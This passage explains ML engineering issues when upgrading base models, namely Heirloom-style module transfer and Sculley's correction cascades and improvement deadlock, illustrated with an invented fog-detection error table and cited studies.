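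Heirloom stayed within 1 point of the old accuracy or exceeded it in all four cases. Upgrading to Qwen3.5-4B with it took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery. Retraining with labels took about 10 minutes and used 5%, but requires the phone to keep the user's tags.

All three methods were tested on language models. A team with a fog module could try Heirloom's approach by running the old detector and module on unlabelled foggy images, then training a new module to match their outputs. The new module would also miss many of the objects the old system missed.

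### Correction cascades

Sculley and colleagues describe a *correction cascade*, in which one model learns to correct another's output, and further models may then correct that one. Each correction is a quick fix but depends on the errors of the model before it. If engineers later remove those errors, the correction remains and can do harm.

In an invented example, the street-scene detector is run on foggy images containing 100 pedestrians. The fog module is the simplest kind. It lowers the confidence threshold for keeping a box from 0.25 to 0.10, because the old base model gives real pedestrians low confidence in fog. The new base model was trained on more foggy images and gives higher confidence to everything it detects in fog, including some shadows and signs.

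| System | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model alone | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Old base model with fog module | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| New base model alone | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| New base model with fog module | 15 | 60 | 75 |

On its own, the new base model makes 32 errors instead of 55. But if the team replaces only the base model, the whole system's errors rise from 40 to 75. Engineers who don't test the new model without the module may reject it. Sculley and colleagues call this an *improvement deadlock*, where making one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

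The drone-tracking study by Pouladi and colleagues contains a milder version of this problem. In dense fog, a team that replaced its clear-trained detector with one trained on half-foggy images would raise its score from 0.34 to 0.44 if it kept the haze remover, or to 0.49 without it. The team would lose a third of the possible gain by keeping the haze remover.

Longer chains of modules are harder to fix. For example, Arif and colleagues trained a bias patch with a toxicity patch already in place, so removing or replacing the toxicity patch could change how well the bias patch works.

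To avoid a cascade, Sculley and colleagues suggest either training the original model to make the correction itself or accepting the extra work of building a separate model. A team that keeps its modules should test each new base model with every module switched off as well as on, and remove any module that no longer helps.
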